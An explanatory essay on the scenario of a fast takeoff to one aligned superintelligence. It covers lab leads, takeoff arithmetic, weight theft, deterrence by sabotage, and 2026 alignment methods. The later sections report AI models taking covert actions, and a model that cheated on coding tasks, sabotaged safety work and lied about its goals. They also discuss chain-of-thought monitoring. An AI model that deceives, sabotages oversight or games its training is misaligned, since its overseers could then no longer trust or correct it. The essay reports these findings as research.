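# Fast Takeoff to a Single Aligned Superintelligence, and Equal Access to It

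## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

A fast takeoff to a single aligned superintelligence is one account of how advanced AI could arrive and leave humanity better off. One laboratory reaches AI far beyond human ability well before its rivals, the system does what its makers meant it to do, and it then keeps later, worse systems from causing a catastrophe. Julian Bradshaw put the idea in a few lines on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. In his version there is a fast takeoff in one lab, "contemporary alignment techniques somehow work", the new system prevents any later unaligned AI from ruining the world, and it gives humanity life and a way to keep growing. (Shrimp get the same, he adds, if the reader is an effective altruist, part of a movement many of whose members worry about animal suffering.)

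Bradshaw claimed little more than that this future was still possible. He wrote that it was perhaps "copium", internet slang for a belief someone holds for comfort. He thought it less likely in a world where companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. He also described it as something like the original, naive plan for AI, from before the "rationalist" community around LessWrong, and the history mostly supports that description.

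### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a collection of them, much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Here, takeoff is fast if it takes weeks to about a year, and slow if it takes many years. Much of what people now call fast would be moderate by the definitions of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the subject much of its vocabulary. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries.

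An AI is aligned when it has the goals and limits its developers intend it to have, whether or not those goals are good for everyone else. An AI built to serve a tyrant is aligned in this sense if it does so faithfully.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. Raw capability doesn't guarantee one. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, points out that the copies of an AI might together far outclass the rest of humanity while thousands of owners control them for their own separate ends. Nobody would then hold a decisive advantage, because the copies would not act as one unit. A world where one agent dominates is called unipolar, and a world where several hold comparable power is called multipolar.

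"Singleton" is probably the most misleading of these words. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton doesn't require an AI or a tyrant. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a sufficiently prescriptive moral code that everyone followed and enforced on each other. It can include a wide variety of people with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives can set its goals. A machine singleton might do so little beyond guaranteeing security that people would hardly notice it day to day. According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination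 problems, such as arms races.

### From Good to Bostrom

Two parts of the scenario, runaway growth and the need for an aligned machine, are more than sixty years old. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "explosion". Good wrote that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

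Good returned to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His central argument, which Gizmodo reprints, is that a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those activities. Good called the resulting feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop this last clause, which is the alignment condition.

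The idea of a single winner appeared a year later, in 1966, as a warning from a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser also quotes. Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly rise to world domination. Other nations would have to hand control to machines of their own or submit, and the process would end in a dictatorship over the whole Earth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) turned these pieces into something like a plan in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written for the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He called an AI "Friendly" if its actions benefit humans and don't harm them. If researchers succeeded in building such AI, the first to pass the human level would become a "Transition Guide", with a different kind of influence on the world from any group of humans. He thought it would probably set up the "Sysop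 Scenario", in which one superintelligence acts as an operating system for the whole Solar System. People could do as they liked with any matter they controlled, but the system would refuse if, for example, they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house.

Yudkowsky argued for a single superintelligence by comparing new AIs to cards dealt from a deck. Suppose each new AI to reach superhuman level founds its own independent community. Most are good, a few turn inward and mistreat their own inhabitants, and sooner or later one is an aggressor that takes over every community without an impregnable defence. If each newcomer has the same independent chance p of being an aggressor, the chance of seeing none among n newcomers is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, for any p above zero. A single protector would put an end to this series of independent newcomers. The argument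 assumes that an aggressor can beat the others, or at least the unprotected ones, and Yudkowsky conceded that at the limit of technology either attack or defence could have the advantage.

The rest of Bradshaw's note is there too. Yudkowsky hoped for "endless growth for every human being", which is very nearly Bradshaw's last clause. And the plan does look naive in places. He expected the work of making an AI Friendly to take at least ten times fewer programmer-hours than the rest of the project. He also thought that people fear power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that minds in general need not share the tendency, so a Transition Guide had no good reason to hold back from acquiring as much power as it could. But on one point he was more careful than a summary suggests. The single protector was his prediction, and he did not want programmers to build it in. If it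 were true that no single entity can be trusted with power, a Friendly AI that understood this would choose many independent civilisations instead. (His later proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would likewise leave the details to what people would want if they knew more and thought better.)

Seven years later, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) made the strategic case for concentrating on the first system. It sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to go along, which can take decades, and it works only if the remaining few can't destroy everything. A local strategy needs one well-funded group. Yudkowsky argued that AI would permit a local strategy if there is a first-mover effect, meaning that the future depends mainly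 on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. One group would then need to build Friendly AI correctly only once. The same assumption makes the job frightening, because the group has to succeed on the first try and before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, though he declined to give narrow confidence intervals. He wanted a strategy that would leave people no worse off if no jump came.

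Bostrom's 2014 book put the speed question into an equation, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but after a point Bostrom calls crossover, most of it comes from the AI. If effort is then proportional to the system's own intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is even faster if recalcitrance falls, but a steep rise in recalcitrance can cancel the feedback. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The notes break his argument into ten steps and describe it as unconvincing. They identify the fifth step as the most controversial. It is the assumption that quick progress around human level must either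 be explosive already or soon bring the AI to crossover.

Bostrom then considered how takeoff speed could lead to a single winner. According to Grace's summary of his chapter, leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. A faster takeoff turns the same lead into a bigger gap in ability. A project with a three-month lead would be about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubled every year, and eight times as capable if it doubled every month.

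Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a guest section for the same post, objected that new technologies usually spread, because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. His objection is strongest against the scenario of a small team with a secret insight, which was natural to imagine in 2014. A lab that already has a large share of the world's AI chips needs a smaller jump.

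### The scenario now

In 2001, Yudkowsky imagined programmers designing a superintelligent mind's architecture by hand, but people now expect superintelligence to develop from large language models. *Foom & Doom 1*, which disagrees with the newer view, estimates that probably over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat these models as being on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. On that view, the intelligence explosion comes from AI doing AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI that can stand in for human researchers to compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months.

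The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed forecast about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads its competitors by three to nine months and uses its AIs to speed up its own research. The story has two endings from roughly the same premises. In one, the company races on with a misaligned system and humanity permanently loses control. In the other, which *AI 2027* calls more hopeful, the company slows down in time and humans keep control. But *Introducing Plan A*, which presents a later scenario from the same group about what good choices would look like, describes the AI 2027 path as one that either ends the world or leaves it under a permanent "techno-oligarchy", whereas Bradshaw's good future is a third outcome.

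### Four conditions

For that third outcome, four things have to go right in order:

P(good) = P(one lab pulls ahead) × P(alignment holds) × P(protection works) × P(the power is used well)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it, so the multiplication is exact and does not assume that the conditions are independent. The second factor, for instance, is the chance that alignment holds given that one lab has already pulled ahead. The relevant estimate is therefore how well alignment methods work at a lab in the middle of a fast takeoff, rather than how well they work in general. The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so high confidence in three of the conditions can't make up for a low probability of the fourth. P(good) covers only this route; a good future could also come through a slow takeoff or through several systems in balance.

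The conditions affect each other, most obviously through speed. A faster takeoff makes it likelier that one lab ends up far ahead, but leaves that lab less time to find out whether its system is aligned. If the other two factors stay the same, extra speed makes the scenario more likely only while the chance of a large lead rises proportionally more than the chance of alignment falls. In 2001, Yudkowsky wanted a self-improving AI to stop and call its programmers after, say, 50,000 unchecked improvements, but he also wrote that the shorter a project's lead, the faster its ascent has to be, or a less careful project will overtake it. A lab that is ahead because it started early has time for such pauses, but a lab with the same lead may not if it is ahead only because its system is improving very quickly.

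The third and fourth conditions are also linked. A system that can stop anyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI can probably stop them from doing many other things, and it has nearly the powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton. If it succeeds at protection, it therefore matters more who decides what the system is for. Alignment doesn't settle that, since it makes the system follow its developers' intentions, whatever those are.

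Equal access bears on this fourth factor. It means that everyone has the same claim on the superintelligence, which might be a claim to its use, its computing power, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), its income or a vote on its rules. Yudkowsky described a version of this in 2001, in which he imagined the Sysop offering each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the Solar System. Nobody could create a new citizen without a minimum allotment of matter and computing power for that citizen, so that people couldn't copy themselves without limit and drive everyone into poverty. His sketch doesn't give people a vote on the Sysop's rules.

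## Could one lab pull far ahead, and would its rivals let it?

At the end of 2026 the leading AI labs were only months apart, as they had been for a couple of years. The first of the four conditions is that one lab ends up far ahead. For that to happen, a lead of months has to produce a much larger gap in capability than it does now, and the argument that it will is mostly arithmetic.

### From months to years

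A lead can be measured by the calendar gap, which is how much later a follower reaches the same level, or by the capability gap, which is how much weaker the follower is at a given moment. As the earlier example of a three-month lead showed, the same calendar gap can mean a small or a large capability gap.

Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another when its AIs become good enough to do most of its research, and its progress then becomes ten times faster. The follower needs three more months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes 3 × 10 = 30 months of ordinary progress. The follower then gets the same tenfold speed-up. If it retraces the leader's path it is still three months behind on the calendar, but those three months now contain two and a half years of ordinary progress. More generally, if m(s) is the leader's speed at time s as a multiple of the ordinary pace,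 and the follower retraces the same path L months later, then

capability gap at time t = ∫ m(s) ds, from s = t − L to s = t

At a constant speed this is just L × m.

A thirty-month lead is large in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a thirty-month lead is about 35 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September 2024 and scored about 137, and the best public model of November 2026 scored 174. The leader in the example would therefore be almost as far ahead of the follower as the best public model of November 2026 was ahead of o1-mini.

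The speed-up would come from a huge increase in research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that global research effort is growing by under 5% a year, and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This hardly matters while AI's contribution to research is tiny, but once it rivals the human contribution, total research effort starts to grow at something like the AI's rate.

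Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same argument with larger numbers in their scenario *AI 2027*. By August 2027, AIs multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 25 at OpenBrain and by 10 at its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is two months behind. Each calendar month then adds another 15 months of ordinary algorithmic progress to the gap. DeepCent also has half as much computing power as OpenBrain, so its lag in calendar time is likely to grow too. A month later, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a new system, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, and its multiplier reaches 50, or roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week. These numbers are assumptions, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call one of the earlier multipliers an "uncertain best guess" in their notes.

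Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for a couple of years. She saw a good chance that a company a few months ahead around the time AI matches people at AI research would quickly develop systems vastly more powerful than everyone else's. Other AIs might then be useless as a defence. If Anthropic led, for example, people might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. Cotra considered keeping several companies at the same level, but a tighter race leaves less room for safety work, and such a balance would be hard to engineer. She thought this kind of lead would be extremely dangerous even if no AI were misaligned.

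Some people go further and expect the lead to be permanent. They think that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow, and at an accelerating rate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief part of the "dominance doctrine". It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion.

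The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion, that a small lead in time gives the leader a period of great superiority. With equal resources, the capability gap grows only while the leader's progress is still accelerating. If the leader hits a ceiling, such as the limits of a particular type of AI, the follower reaches it three months later and the gap closes. Whether the leader's superiority becomes permanent depends on what it does during that period.

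### How strong is the loop?

The largest multipliers are so high partly because of what they measure. Those in *AI 2027* apply only to progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so they count a fourfold algorithmic speed-up as roughly a twofold speed-up overall. On the same split, if the supply of chips grows at its usual pace, a tenfold algorithmic speed-up makes overall progress about 5.5 times faster, and the 30 months in the example become 16 or 17.

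Experiments also limit how fast research can go, because testing new ideas takes chips and time. If a tenth of all research time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, no amount of extra thinking can make research more than ten times faster. A fiftyfold speed-up requires that share to be 2% or less. *AI 2027* allows for this limit. When OpenBrain gets a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running at 30 times human speed, its algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI. To do better, the AIs need research taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running. In the story, they acquire it later than coding skill because the feedback is slower.

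Some evidence about this bottleneck comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2026 that its staff were producing eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what that might imply. Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers used to spend half their time coding. Then even infinitely fast coding could only double the output of both, because the other work would fill all the time available. An eightfold increase in code rules out a bottleneck that strict, unless much of the extra code is useless.

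The analysis, which is also on METR's site (METR, 2026), leaves two possible explanations. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster while additional code is worth little, or it may have sped up less while additional code is worth a lot. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion. As an example of how the gains can be lost, a commenter on his post described a team that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

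Ideas also get harder to find. In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a report for the research group Forethought, asked whether AI could set off an explosion through better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. Their answer turns on one number, r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. If AIs do all the research, their effort is proportional to the level of the software, A, and

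growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

When r is above 1, growth gets faster as the software improves. With r at 1.2, for example, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. When r is below 1, growth slows down even though the AIs are improving themselves, and at 0.7 each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. A small difference in r can therefore determine whether growth speeds up or slows down, and the data on r are poor.

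In a follow-up later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. At those average speeds, a three-month lead would be worth at least nine months of ordinary progress in the first case and at least 30 months in the second. Even these fairly sympathetic modellers therefore consider the tenfold example somewhat unlikely.

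Kokotajlo's own group became more cautious too, at least for a while. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, treats coding, computing power for experiments and research taste as separate inputs. It forecast full automation of coding about three years later than the group's previous model had, mainly because the group expected less speed-up from partly automated research than before. A fast takeoff still happens in the new model if the AIs' research taste improves faster than good ideas run out.

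In 2018, Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow. He reasoned that someone will have an AI that is mediocre at AI research before anyone has one that is superb at it, and that companies will already be investing heavily to get what they can out of the mediocre one. He therefore expected economic growth to speed up worldwide before the superb AI arrived. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In such a world, rivals and governments would have powerful AI of their own well before anybody had superintelligence.

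Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that even a slow takeoff can give someone a decisive strategic advantage, because a lead of the same length matters more when growth is faster. At 3% growth, world output takes about 23 years to double. If it doubled every year, a country one year behind would be as far behind economically as a country 23 years behind is today. The argument depends on whether leads, measured in calendar time, shrink as fast as progress accelerates. Christiano's point that technologies spread is a reason to expect them to shrink somewhat. But recruiting people, building data centres and negotiating licences don't become ten times faster just because the leader's research does.

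Better software also takes time to have physical effects. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptical view that even the most brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts much faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. A lab could be years ahead in AI, and perhaps in hacking, with no more factories than its rivals. That would limit the damage it could do in the first few months, but would do much less to help its rivals catch up in AI itself.

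### What the evidence of 2026 shows

The best evidence on whether the loop is already running comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviews with key staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

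Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, with a lot of uncertainty. METR found that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. People still run the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive, but METR gave these informal polls very little weight. A person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

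These results count against the view that partial automation barely matters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the acceleration was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial. The comparison is roughly right, since OpenBrain's overall progress in *AI 2027* doubles in March 2027, five months after METR's estimate for Anthropic.

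Still, a doubling is far less than a tenfold increase. It makes a three-month lead worth six months of ordinary progress, which is not nearly enough for world domination. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The estimate might be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

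The public record shows a close race between labs. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch AI index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That lead is about four months of progress at 14 points a year, or about two months if the frontier is now moving twice as fast. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied it. Fable 5.2 also took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

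In an investor presentation that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models now exist, and at least three companies can claim to have trained the best. The later cycles have hardly begun, so several companies could still pull too far ahead for the rest to catch up, but the prediction doesn't support the idea of a single winner.

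Public scores are an imperfect guide to real leads, however. METR's estimate included three models that finished training between July and October and that Anthropic had not yet released when METR wrote. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include these models. A delay of a few months between training and release is as long as the gap between the top labs, so a lab could be ahead privately while it looked level, or even behind, in public. If one did pull far ahead, the rest of the world might not learn of it for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that Anthropic's public report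 that August understated the acceleration.

### Copying, theft and seizure

A follower can learn some of what the leader knows without rediscovering it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and OpenBrain's employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. Real companies worry about this too. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what is speeding up AI development would risk giving others a road map. If he's right, a fairly short document could save a rival a lot of time.

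Followers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which engineers call distillation. A company that sells its best system gives rivals at least some of the access they need to do this. It can withhold that access by keeping the system for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in early 2027, and Cotra thinks a real company might do the same. The company would give up revenue, but it may find that worthwhile if the model can do the work of thousands of researchers.

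Theft of the weights is more drastic, because the thief gets a working copy of the system, which can also do the thief's research once AI research is automated. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February. DeepCent briefly catches up, but by August it is again two months behind and moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks chips. After the theft, OpenBrain also closes many of its fast network connections, so copying out the next model would take months. Stolen weights therefore help most when the thief has plenty of computing power and can steal repeatedly. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. This seems more plausible for a lab with ordinary corporate security than for one with military protection.

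The leader's own government may be its most effective rival. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #173*). The stated reason was a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards, which Mowshowitz thought amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code. The models came back on 1 July. The episode shows how quickly a government can stop a company from selling a model, but it's weaker evidence that a government would notice and stop internal research, where an intelligence explosion would happen.

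Government seizure of the leading lab would not necessarily reduce its lead. In *AI 2027*, officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain, but the President's advisers, who come from the technology industry, persuade him to wait. Later the White House draws up plans to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. A government that sees itself in a race has a strong reason to strengthen its country's leading lab. That lab could end up under state control and much further ahead than competition would have allowed.

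### Sabotage and war

Foreign governments have fewer legal ways to stop a lab, but they can use sabotage and force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, states watch each other's AI projects, and if one makes a bid for dominance, the others sabotage it. They might begin with spies and covert damage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this response, none should make the attempt, and no lab gets to run a fast takeoff on its own.

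Sabotage has to be very reliable to deter anyone, because it mostly just takes away the prize, whereas nuclear retaliation destroys the attacker's cities. Let V be the value of a successful bid, C the loss from a failed one, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. A bid is worth making whenever (1 − s)V > sC. If V is ten times C, sabotage has to succeed more than ten times out of eleven to deter a bid. People who believe the winner gets the whole world would put V far higher than that.

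Critics doubted that mutual sabotage could be so reliable, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for changes that would let the scheme meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues, who cite both, think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work. Strikes on data centres might, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks do little damage to DeepCent because it has cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

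Would-be saboteurs also have to know when to act. Satellites can count missiles, but they can't measure AI capabilities. METR spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and still could not tell whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a harder judgement with less information, and perhaps quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the time pressure by imagining twentieth-century history running ten times faster, which makes the Cuban missile crisis last 31 hours. Governments wouldn't deliberate ten times faster just because research did, so a very fast takeoff could be over before rivals agreed that it had started.

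Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three dangers: a rival may overtake the country that started it, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. They also give reasons to doubt that war would follow. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it's too late for a preventive attack, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. But states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war for similar reasons in the Cuban missile crisis. Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion on the other side would make an attack more likely. Taiwan is an obvious place for one to begin, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and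 its status is already disputed.

The danger of war therefore depends on how strongly governments believe a decisive lead is possible. While they doubt it, the leader is fairly safe from attack. If they become convinced that a few months could decide the outcome, they have a motive to strike early, and the leader has a motive to hide what it's doing, which makes everyone else more suspicious. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is obviously racing to superintelligence yet, but they worry that American talk of a race could start one.

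The main reply in favour of racing is that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead, so that it could use part of its lead for extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion and then negotiate rules for everyone from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China won't attack first, that it will then accept America's terms or be defeated without intolerable damage, and that the US government will care about safety once it's ahead. The lead also has to be long enough to allow a pause. A lab three months ahead that stops for one month to test its system gives up a third of its lead, and if progress is running at ten times the ordinary speed, it forgoes ten months' worth of ordinary progress.

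## Would the lab's alignment methods hold at that speed?

A lead gives a lab time to work on safety, but the time only helps if the lab has methods that work. When OpenAI announced a team to align superintelligence in 2023, it wrote that its techniques depended on people being able to supervise AI and therefore "will not scale to superintelligence" (quoted in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*). By late 2026 the leading labs could train away many kinds of bad behaviour that they knew how to measure, but they were much worse at telling why a model behaved well.

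### What the methods have to achieve

Alignment methods work fairly well in everyday use. Chatbots mostly do what people ask, and refuse most of what their makers want them to refuse. In a fast takeoff, the methods also have to work on the first system able to take over, because nobody may get a chance to correct a failure. They have to keep working on each successor, because AIs do most of the work of designing the next AI. And the lab has to be able to tell an aligned system from one that only looks aligned, or it won't know when to stop.

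Errors can build up from one successor to the next. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its alignment, and nothing can repair a failure. Then ten generations in a row succeed with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Repair changes the result a lot. Let p be the chance that an aligned system has an aligned successor, and r the chance that a misaligned system has one. If both stay constant, the chance that a given generation is aligned settles at

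r / (1 − p + r)

With p at 95% and r at 50%, this is 91%, but with r at zero it is zero. For a mild fault such as flattery, r may be high because the system isn't trying to preserve the fault. If a system deliberately passes on its own goals, r falls towards zero, and if a system takes over, the sequence ends.

Good behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model is aligned, because a model that isn't reliably aligned can do just as well in them. Kokotajlo and colleagues list three possibilities that a lab can't rule out when its model seems to follow its written specification. The model may be following the specification for now as a means to some other goal, it may only be trying to appear to follow it, or it may have learned to follow it in familiar situations but not in new ones.

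### The methods of 2026

A language model starts out without a character of its own. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that it can continue a text in the style of whoever seems to be writing it, and that developers then train it to play one part, usually a friendly assistant. Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The grader may be a person comparing two answers, another AI applying written principles, or a program that checks whether code runs. Human feedback is supposed to teach the model things that people recognise but can't easily write down as rules. AI feedback applies that judgement to far more examples than people could read.

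Labs also write down how they want their models to behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, a long description of the character it intends Claude to have. Anthropic hopes that a model that has absorbed the reasons for a rule will act well in cases that no rule or example covers.

Interpretability research looks for the causes of a model's behaviour inside its network, so that a lab doesn't have to judge the model by its behaviour alone. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance then suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. The researchers found an internal pattern that became more active when models misbehaved in this way. Turning the pattern up made the model less aligned, and turning it down made the model more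 aligned. Some further training on correct information also moved the model back towards normal behaviour.

A check that takes less work is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI safety researcher, said that this had "no good substitute now" and that he was deeply worried because it was getting harder to do, according to the newsletter Transformer.

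Finally, labs want AI to do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules). The best methods reduced the failures significantly and left the models' general abilities largely intact. A fast takeoff depends on automated alignment research more than on anything else, since human researchers would have no other way to keep pace. But public benchmarks already measure the failures these agents worked on, and such benchmarks presumably wouldn't detect a plot to take over.

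### Why they might be enough

Alignment doesn't have to be perfect at the start if a roughly aligned system helps correct its successor. Such a system might flatter people and cut corners, but it would also report faults when asked and look for better training methods, which would keep r high in the formula above.

Aligning a model quickly is easier if good traits spread beyond the cases a lab trains on. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that some people, including Yudkowsky, thought this might be very good news. If one bad habit can corrupt a model's whole character, a few good ones might improve it, and a lab wouldn't have to teach every good trait separately.

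According to The Decoder's report on "beneficial trait" training, OpenAI researchers in 2026 mixed a small amount of training for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction into a model's usual RL. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of cheating and deception, and training without any health or science data improved results on health. Hostile prompts and harmful retraining did much less damage to the model with trait training than to one given only the usual RL.

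Other experiments show that labs can fix specific problems. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that training against covert actions cut the rate of such actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The 26 tests differed from the training, so the models had not just memorised the answers, though a few serious cases remained. A rate of 0.4% is very good for an ordinary product, but a system that made a thousand such decisions would have a 98% chance of at least one covert action, if the cases were independent. If those actions were random lapses, though, they would not be part of a plan.

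In 2025, Anthropic found an unusual fix for a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had also begun to sabotage safety work and lie about its goals. Ordinary human feedback improved the model's behaviour in conversation but not in programming. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that telling the model during training that it was allowed to cheat greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating made it worse. It's encouraging that such a simple change worked, but less so that the obvious remedy backfired.

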